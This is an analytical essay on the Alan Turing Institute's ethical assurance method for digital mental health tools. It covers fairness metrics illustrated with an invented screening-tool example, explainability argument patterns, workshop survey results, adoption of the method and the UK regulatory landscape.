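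Suppose a company makes a tool that screens people for mental health problems and flags those who may need help. The tool and all the figures are invented.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People screened | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People in need | 100 | 100 |
| In need and flagged | 80 | 60 |
| In need and missed | 20 | 40 |
| Not in need but flagged | 90 | 90 |
| Accuracy | 89% | 87% |
| Share of need missed | 20% | 40% |
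| Share of people not in need who are flagged | 10% | 10% |

The company could truthfully report that accuracy is almost the same in both groups, but this is very weak evidence of fairness, because most people in both groups don't need help and the tool classifies most of them correctly. A tool that flagged nobody would be 90% accurate in each group.

The tool meets predictive equality exactly, since it wrongly flags 10% of people not in need in both groups. It comes close to statistical parity, flagging 17% of group A and 15% of group B. But it fails on equal opportunity, because a person in need is twice as likely to be missed in group B as in group A.

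These figures affect the claims in the pattern differently:

- They undermine the claim that the model performs without discrimination across subgroups, unless the company can defend a definition of fairness that ignores missed need. That would be hard for a screening tool, whose purpose is to find people who need help.
- They partly support the bias argument, because the company has identified a disparity. It still has to reduce the disparity or explain why it has not.
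- They cast doubt on the claim about helping the most vulnerable if group B is the more disadvantaged group. They cannot settle it, because being flagged is not the same as getting better.
- They reveal nothing about exclusion, since the table leaves out everybody who was never screened.

The company could improve some of the numbers without helping anyone. It could achieve statistical parity by flagging 20 more people in group B who did not need help. It could also remove the gap in missed need by making the tool worse for group A, so that it missed 40 people in need there too. Kaas and colleagues warn that formal definitions of fairness are easy to game in this way. The second change would leave 20 more people without help and clearly breach the positive duty to benefit people, so there is good reason to include that duty in the pattern.

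The pattern doesn't specify how large a gap is acceptable, so somebody has to decide whether a gap of 20 percentage points rules the tool out and whether 5 points would be tolerable. If the test included 100 people in need in each group, a measured gap of 20 points could plausibly reflect a true gap of about 8 to 32 points. A sensible team would agree a limit with the people affected before running the test, because afterwards it would be tempted to choose one that the tool had already met.

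A company that followed the fairness pattern would have to give its reasons for preferring some measures of fairness to others. COMPAS, a system used in American courts to predict whether defendants will reoffend, has been judged by conflicting measures. The news organisation ProPublica found that it was more likely to wrongly label Black defendants as high risk, and more likely to wrongly label white defendants as low risk. Defenders replied that a given score meant roughly the same likelihood of reoffending whatever the defendant's race, and both findings can be true of the same system. According to Kaas and colleagues, the company has never made public its reasons for choosing the measures it prefers.

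### Two kinds of explanation

Explanations matter for different reasons depending on whether a clinician or software makes the decision. Software that advises a clinician may bias the clinician's judgement. If software decides by itself, nobody can hold it morally or legally responsible, so a person has to be able to find out what went wrong and tell those affected.

The second pattern's goal claim is that appropriate explanations about the system are available and accessible to the people it affects. Burr and Powell divide these explanations into two kinds, following the guidance written with the Information Commissioner's Office. A process-based explanation shows that the team followed good practice in designing and using the system. An outcome-based explanation uses everyday language to give the reasoning behind a particular result.

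Someone flagged by the hypothetical screening tool might want both kinds of explanation. She could learn from an outcome-based explanation which of her answers led to the flag, but only from an account of how the company tested the tool could she learn that it misses 40% of the people in group B who need help.

#### Explaining the process

To show **transparency and accountability**, a developer mostly needs documents where people can find out who in the organisation is accountable, why the team collected and used its data, and who paid for the work.

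The argument over **responsible project governance** has three parts. One is meaningful engagement, which means that the people affected should understand how the system uses their data and find the team's definition of the problem acceptable. A university that wants to reduce dropout and a student who wants to feel better may define the problem differently, and the definition shapes what the team builds.

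To claim that a model is interpretable, developers must show that it is accurate enough, compared with the alternatives, without being too hard to interpret. They must also show that the methods that generate explanations are reliable and represent how the model really works. Developers often explain a complex model with a second, simpler method that approximates its reasoning, and this approximation can be convincing even when it is wrong.

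The last part is accessible communication. The team must be able to convey uncertainty, such as when the system gives a probability instead of a yes or no. The interface must also deliver explanations in time to be useful. A clinician in an emergency has less time to read an explanation than a patient at home.

#### Explaining the outcome

To argue that a system supports **informed and autonomous decision-making**, a developer must show that the system's reasons are detailed enough for someone to give informed consent or contest a result. The way the system presents a result should not undermine people's ability to decide for themselves. The pattern also includes accessible ways to challenge the system and seek redress, and methods that let auditors examine its behaviour over time.

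The argument over **sustainable impact** concerns the longer term. Burr and Powell compare a chatbot that keeps giving the same irrelevant explanation to a person who is always late and gives the same excuse each time. People eventually stop believing either. The argument includes a claim that long-term use is unlikely to harm users' judgement. The workshop group that discussed newly qualified psychiatrists was also worried about this kind of harm.

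It also requires the team to be able to give people meaningful evidence about clinical safety and efficacy. This requirement concerns disclosure, so a company could meet it by openly sharing a trial with disappointing results. Burr and Powell recommend a separate assurance case to show that a product is safe and works.

Many claims in this pattern describe explanations as "accessible" or "meaningful". A team could easily support these claims by showing that it had published the explanations, without checking whether anyone understood them.

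### The 2024 draft

A later draft, the TEA-DT project's *Explainability Argument Pattern*, deals with this weakness. It was a working document for a 2024 workshop on digital twins in healthcare. A digital twin is a virtual model of a real thing, such as a patient's heart, kept up to date with data from the original.

The goal is much narrower than in 2022: "The outputs of the digital twin are explainable to patients." A trained healthcare professional gives the explanation in a hospital or GP surgery. The draft groups its claims under five "strategies", a term from safety engineering that the 2022 version had dropped. They cover how staff communicate with patients, whether patients understand, how staff are trained, what the explanations include, and transparency.

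Several claims from 2022 reappear, including those on communicating uncertainty, contesting decisions and representing the model faithfully. The new claims are more practical. Explanations should work for patients of different ages, cultures and levels of education, and staff should be trained to give them. There should be a way to assess what patients have understood, and staff should use patients' feedback to improve explanations.

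Some of the claims are weak. The claim that the outputs "are explainable to patients through verbal communication during a consultation" only repeats the goal and adds a method of delivery. The narrower scope is also a drawback, because the draft has no claim about funding and conflicts of interest, which users cared about in 2022, or about informed consent.

This time, in the TEA-DT project, the team showed participants a pattern. The team asked them whether the goal was clear, whether the strategies supported it and which claims were missing, and told them to assume that many were. They could also suggest types of evidence and flag any claims they would not know how to support.

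### Why neither pattern prescribes evidence

The 2022 patterns set out claims but don't specify the evidence needed to support them. A team has to decide whether to use a clinical trial, a user survey or something else. Burr and Powell argue that it is too difficult to prescribe evidence without knowing the context, the technique and the intended users. They also say developers and regulators should be free to decide what counts as good evidence as standards develop, and many of those standards did not yet exist.

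Burr and Powell suggest that developers choose evidence by asking whether it is relevant to the claim it supports, whether it is sufficient, and whether the whole case justifies the goal. They also point to existing tools that can supply some of the evidence, such as model cards, which are short documents describing a model's performance and ethical issues.

The first reason is convincing. A mood diary that only stores what its user types does not need a statistical test of fairness, but a system that analyses patients' speech does, probably with separate results for different accents. If the pattern required the same evidence for both, it would either burden the diary's developer unnecessarily or require too little from the speech system's developer.

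But this freedom makes cases hard to compare. A developer at the professionals' workshop said that the open-ended method "may pose a difficulty for comparing assurance cases between manufacturers". Burr and Powell replied that argument patterns and further guidance would help. The patterns ensure that two companies address the same topics, but each company can still choose the evidence that makes its product look good. One could support its claim of non-discrimination with accuracy figures of 89% and 87%, while another reported that its tool missed 20% of people in need in one group and 40% in the other. A buyer would probably prefer the first company's product, even though both sets of figures could describe the same tool.

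Burr and Leslie expected common standards to emerge as organisations reused successful patterns. Worked examples might speed this up. *Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance of Digital Health and Healthcare* (Burr, Arana and colleagues, 2024) later applied the method to fairness in two case studies, one on predicting high blood pressure in people with diabetes and the other on heart imaging. In the meantime, a regulator or a group of buyers could take the simpler step of requiring every company with a screening tool to publish its missed cases and false alarms for each group of people screened. The acceptable gap between groups could still be debated in each context.

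## Does the method work, and has anyone adopted it?

The project's main test of its method was a short anonymous survey after the professionals' second workshop. Fifteen regulators, policymakers, developers and researchers answered it. They said how far they agreed that trustworthy assurance would help to identify ethical risks in a mental health technology and that it would help to show others that the technology is trustworthy.

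| Response | Helps identify ethical risks | Helps communicate trustworthiness |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 4 | 4 |
| Agree | 9 | 8 |
| Undecided | 2 | 3 |
| Disagree or strongly disagree | 0 | 0 |

Nobody disagreed, which is encouraging given that neither workshop group had managed to finish a case. But the respondents had just learned the method from the people who developed it, and had tried it on an invented product. They could judge whether it sounded useful, but not whether it would make a real product fairer or help a buyer choose a better one.

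Burr and Powell also break the answers down by profession, but their figures contain a mistake. The counts add up to 13 for the question about risks and 17 for the question about communication. Most likely somebody swapped the numbers of developers who chose "agree", which appear as two and four. Swapping them back gives 15 answers to each question, five each from policymakers, developers and researchers. If that is right, every researcher agreed with both statements, while two of the five policymakers were undecided on each. Five people are too few to generalise from, but policymakers' views matter because they are the ones who could require companies to use the method.

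The report's introduction refers to "strong evidence" that the method will have positive effects, but its conclusion refers to "tentative evidence", which is the more accurate description.

University administrators liked the idea too. One called it "bloody brilliant", and another thought it would help staff question vendors who arrive with slick presentations. But one wanted "a really quick way of working out" whether a product deserved attention, and an assurance case takes time to read. Somebody also has to check that the evidence supports the claims.

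### Objections from the people who would use it

The survey's written answers are more useful than its scores, because they explain why a company or a buyer might not bother.

The most serious worry was about incentives. "Assurance may be not in the interest of profit", one researcher wrote. Developers said business deadlines left little time for ethics, and one asked what the incentive was to use such methods. Burr and Powell concede that they had no "theory of change", an account of how organisations would come to adopt the method. Their best suggestion is for public bodies to require companies bidding for a contract to submit an assurance case for a relevant goal, such as non-discrimination. Universities could do the same together, perhaps through AMOSSHE, because their combined purchasing power is considerable.

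This could exclude small companies that can't afford the work, so Burr and Powell also propose public collections of cases and patterns for anyone to adapt. One developer's experience suggests this would help. Uptake of data protection policies rose most when the developer's organisation began offering standard policies to start from.

Procurement could plausibly encourage adoption, since it gives companies a commercial reason to produce an assurance case. But this depends on buyers caring about the result, and the manager who renewed a £15,000 contract as a defence against freedom of information requests probably would not have read an assurance case.

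A policymaker pointed out that many equality impact assessments are "little more than a tickbox exercise". Burr and Powell reply that a team should build its case throughout the project, using the lifecycle model as a guide, rather than write it up at the end. A conscientious team would do this, but the buyer sees the finished case and can't easily tell whether the team wrote it over two years or in the final week. Making cases compulsory is meant to fix weak incentives, but it would also bring in companies that only want to win the contract, which could make box-ticking worse. Buyers could partly protect themselves by asking for dated workshop notes and earlier versions of the case.

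Another policymaker thought the method was compatible with existing rules, such as the NHS's Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC) and NICE's evidence standards for digital health products, but might overlap "considerably" with them, "creating confusion and overload for developers". One developer wanted to work on the ethical case alongside the clinical safety case and the data protection assessment, and to update it whenever the product changed. That would save effort, because the same documents could serve several purposes. A further suggestion, to use goals such as complying with data protection law, is less attractive. Burr and Powell started from the view that a legal product can still be unethical, and a case that only demonstrated compliance would not address that problem.

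Students and administrators also thought that a full assurance case contained too much information for most students. Burr and Powell agree that a university should publish a summary and make the full case available to anyone who wants it. But the summary is only as good as the checking behind it, and many student services teams lack the technical skills to do that checking. Burr and Powell want national bodies, such as AMOSSHE or the Office for Students, to advise universities or help them develop these skills. They also warn against treating an assurance case as approval for every setting, since evidence that is good enough for one may not be for another.

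### From mental health to air traffic control

Developers at the workshops had asked for worked examples to copy. The projects that followed produced some, but in other fields.

The UK government published the Alan Turing Institute's mental health work as a case study in its collection of AI assurance techniques. In it, the Institute acknowledges that an assurance case needs wide involvement and expertise, and that large or scattered teams can struggle to find the time. The case study lists only general benefits, such as clearer communication, and names no company that has experienced them. *Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance Platform*, a later government case study by the Institute and the University of York, covers the software for building assurance cases. Both case studies publicize the method, which is useful but doesn't mean that anyone has adopted it.

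The IEEE, an engineering association that publishes technical standards, started a programme on the ethical assurance of mental healthcare technology. Its aim was to bring together people from around the world to develop standards and best practices, which the 2022 method needed. The IEEE invites anyone interested to join, but it mentions no standard or report produced by the programme.

The follow-on project with York extended the work to digital healthcare in general and to mobile robots, according to the university. It led to the 2024 report on digital health by Burr and colleagues, whose 17 authors include Habli but not Powell.

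The team behind that report held new workshops, where incentives came up again. Practitioners said that companies tended to think about ethics only once they had identified a specific risk, or once harm had occurred and their reputation was in danger. Companies put more resources into privacy and security, where the law was strong. This supports the idea that companies will adopt the method when someone requires it, and that persuasion alone won't be enough. Regulators liked the idea that developers would have to justify their claims about fairness, but wondered how a developer could vouch for how other people use a system after deployment.

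The report's two case studies show what happens when people apply the method to real software.

One concerns a system that York researchers developed to predict which patients with type 2 diabetes are at risk of high blood pressure. They used 42,000 patient records from the Bradford area. Burr and colleagues considered what a fairness case would have to justify at each stage of the project lifecycle. Several decisions needed better reasons than they had. The researchers had chosen their models because other diabetes researchers commonly used them, and had tested them with the default measures in their software, which don't compare groups of patients. They had filled gaps in patients' records with the average from other patients. There are many ways to deal with missing data, and each can affect fairness differently.

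The other case study is about a research tool that measures scar tissue in the heart, for which the team drafted part of an assurance case, with six claims. The strongest evidence was a study showing that the tool gave consistent results when different people used it. The team had no evidence yet for its claim that the tool's images help patients take part in decisions. To support a claim of non-discrimination, the team pointed out that 42% of the patients in the data were women. Balanced data makes equal accuracy more likely but doesn't demonstrate it, and the team still needed to check the tool's accuracy for other groups, such as older people.

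These exercises are better evidence for the method than the survey, because they exposed specific gaps in real projects. According to Burr and colleagues, the heart team had never used argument-based assurance and found the structure helpful. But both systems were still in development, so neither could have a full assurance case yet. People who had developed the method also took part in the analysis. A company working alone might not find the same gaps, or might prefer not to write them down.

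The next project moved further from mental health. In its news article *Advancing trust and ethics in AI-enabled and digital healthcare systems* (2024), the University of York said it hoped developers would use the tool and announced that the work would continue with digital twins. DT Hub's *Trustworthy and ethical assurance of digital twins* describes the new work as a wide-ranging scoping project whose objectives included developing the platform. The project ran from March to September 2024. Since then, a research programme on digital twins of the heart and circulation has helped to fund the platform.

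*A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, January 2026) applied the method to a virtual model of UK airspace that researchers use to train and test AI air traffic controllers. The goal claim is that the model has "sufficient fidelity and accuracy for its intended uses". The case includes the strategies that the 2022 version had dropped, and records the team's assumptions and reasons for choosing particular tests.

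The case is unfinished, and Keane and colleagues do not yet claim to have assured the model. They use the case to map the evidence they still have to produce. They leave out safety, security, ethics and explainability for now because the model is currently used in research. The Turing extended a safety method to ethical goals, but one of the method's most detailed applications is to a technical goal. Two of the seven authors work for NATS, the UK's main provider of air traffic services. Their involvement is the clearest sign that an organisation outside the universities and the Turing finds the method useful, although Burr is also an author.

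### Has a mental health company used it?

No maker of mental health technology appears to have published a TEA case for one of its products. The Turing, York and the UK government have all promoted the method without naming a company that has. The Turing has had four years to mention a commercial user in mental health, and would have had good reason to do so, though a company could have built a case privately or shared one without attracting attention.

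The platform is free and open source. According to the Alan Turing Institute, it has a tool for building cases, training materials and a "Discover" section where people can browse cases and patterns that others have made public. Team members can comment on individual parts of a case. The code's public page, the Alan Turing Institute's *Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance Platform*, shows that the developers worked steadily, merging 46 sets of changes in a year. It also shows 29 "stars", which are bookmarks from other programmers, and eight copies made for separate development. These numbers are small, but they are a poor measure of use because anybody can build a case on the website without looking at the code.

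The mental health material has fared worse. The Alan Turing Institute has archived the code for the website of its 2022 report, *Trustworthy Assurance*, after more than three years without changes.

TEA Techniques, a newer part of the platform, could still help a mental health company. The Alan Turing Institute's *Project Information* describes it as a catalogue of ways to produce evidence, arranged by goals such as fairness and explainability. Each entry gives examples, limitations and links to software or research, so a developer who doesn't know how to test for fairness would have somewhere to start. However, the catalogue is for every field, and companies can still choose whichever technique makes their product look best, as they can with the 2022 patterns.

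### What regulators and others have done since

Regulators have concentrated on whether mental health products are safe and effective. The MHRA and NICE began a joint programme on digital mental health technology in May 2023 with Wellcome Trust funding. Its second phase started in May 2026 and will last until autumn 2028, according to the MHRA's programme page.

The programme has already produced guidance to help developers work out whether their product counts as a medical device. It has also changed the MHRA's Yellow Card website to make clear that people can report problems with mental health apps there. This is worthwhile because hardly any participants in Woodnewton's 2024 study would have reported a faulty app to a regulator. Online materials explain to patients and professionals how to choose a regulated product.

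The MHRA has also sponsored a standard for clinical studies of these products, which BSI, the UK's standards body, plans to publish in early 2027. It will recommend what to compare a product with, whom to include in a study, which outcomes to measure and how long to follow participants. Burr and Powell had left questions like these to future standards. *Strength of Evidence to Support Decision-Making* (2026), a study of NICE's evaluations, supports the need for such a standard, describing concerns about poor monitoring of harms and the large number of people who soon stop using the products. A TEA case could cite a study that followed the standard as evidence that an app improves outcomes, but the study would provide little evidence about whether users had understood what they consented to.

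The DTAC is closer to the procurement requirement that Burr and Powell wanted, because NHS buyers use it to assess products. A company could reuse much of its DTAC paperwork in an assurance case, but under the 2022 criteria it would need new evidence for most claims about fairness.

These bodies divide the work in a way that leaves gaps. *Artificial intelligence in the psychologist's toolkit* (2026) cites a parliamentary briefing that found a complex mix of UK regulators and standards for AI mental health tools, and uncertainty about who is responsible for safety and effectiveness once a tool becomes part of routine care. An assurance case could at least put the answers for one product in one place, but it can't give a regulator powers it lacks.

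Attoe, Szekely and colleagues (2026) present a rival framework specifically for mental health in *The Mental Health Technology Assessment of Quality (MTAQ)*. They surveyed 309 people and held focus groups with 101, including service users, clinicians, academics and digital health experts. The framework's three core domains are user experience, data and evidence, and it includes a structured process for evaluating a product. They were especially concerned about tools that people use outside formal healthcare.

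MTAQ looks closer to what the university administrators asked for. A buyer who assesses every app on the same three domains can compare them, whereas two assurance cases may have different goals and kinds of evidence. But a fixed framework can miss a problem specific to one product, such as a decision support system slowly weakening a trainee psychiatrist's judgement. A university could sensibly use MTAQ to draw up a shortlist and then ask for an assurance case from any company whose product monitors students or influences their treatment. Attoe and colleagues set out to develop a framework, which doesn't in itself show whether it leads buyers to better products, and the same applies to TEA.

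### Services that run on another company's chatbot

Both the 2022 patterns and the newer frameworks are harder to apply when a mental health service runs on another company's general-purpose chatbot. The firm offering the service could still provide evidence about its own work, such as who is accountable, who paid for it, how it consulted users and what happens when someone appears to be in danger. It could also test the chatbot's replies with people of different ages, dialects and conditions, and run a trial of the whole service. But it would depend on the supplier for evidence about where the training data came from and what was done to reduce bias. It would also struggle to show that the chatbot's explanations reflect how the model works, because a chatbot can give a convincing reason for its advice that has little to do with how it produced it. Test results could become out of date when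 the supplier changed the model, so the firm would need a contract that gave it notice of changes and time to repeat its tests. Many people use chatbots directly, with no such firm involved. *Governing AI in Mental Health* (2025), a review of American state laws, reports that tens of millions of people already use AI systems for companionship, emotional support or mental health questions, or as stand-in therapists. If the chatbot's maker never designed it to affect anyone's mental health, it falls outside even the Turing's deliberately loose definition of digital mental health technology, and nobody may feel obliged to write an assurance case for it.
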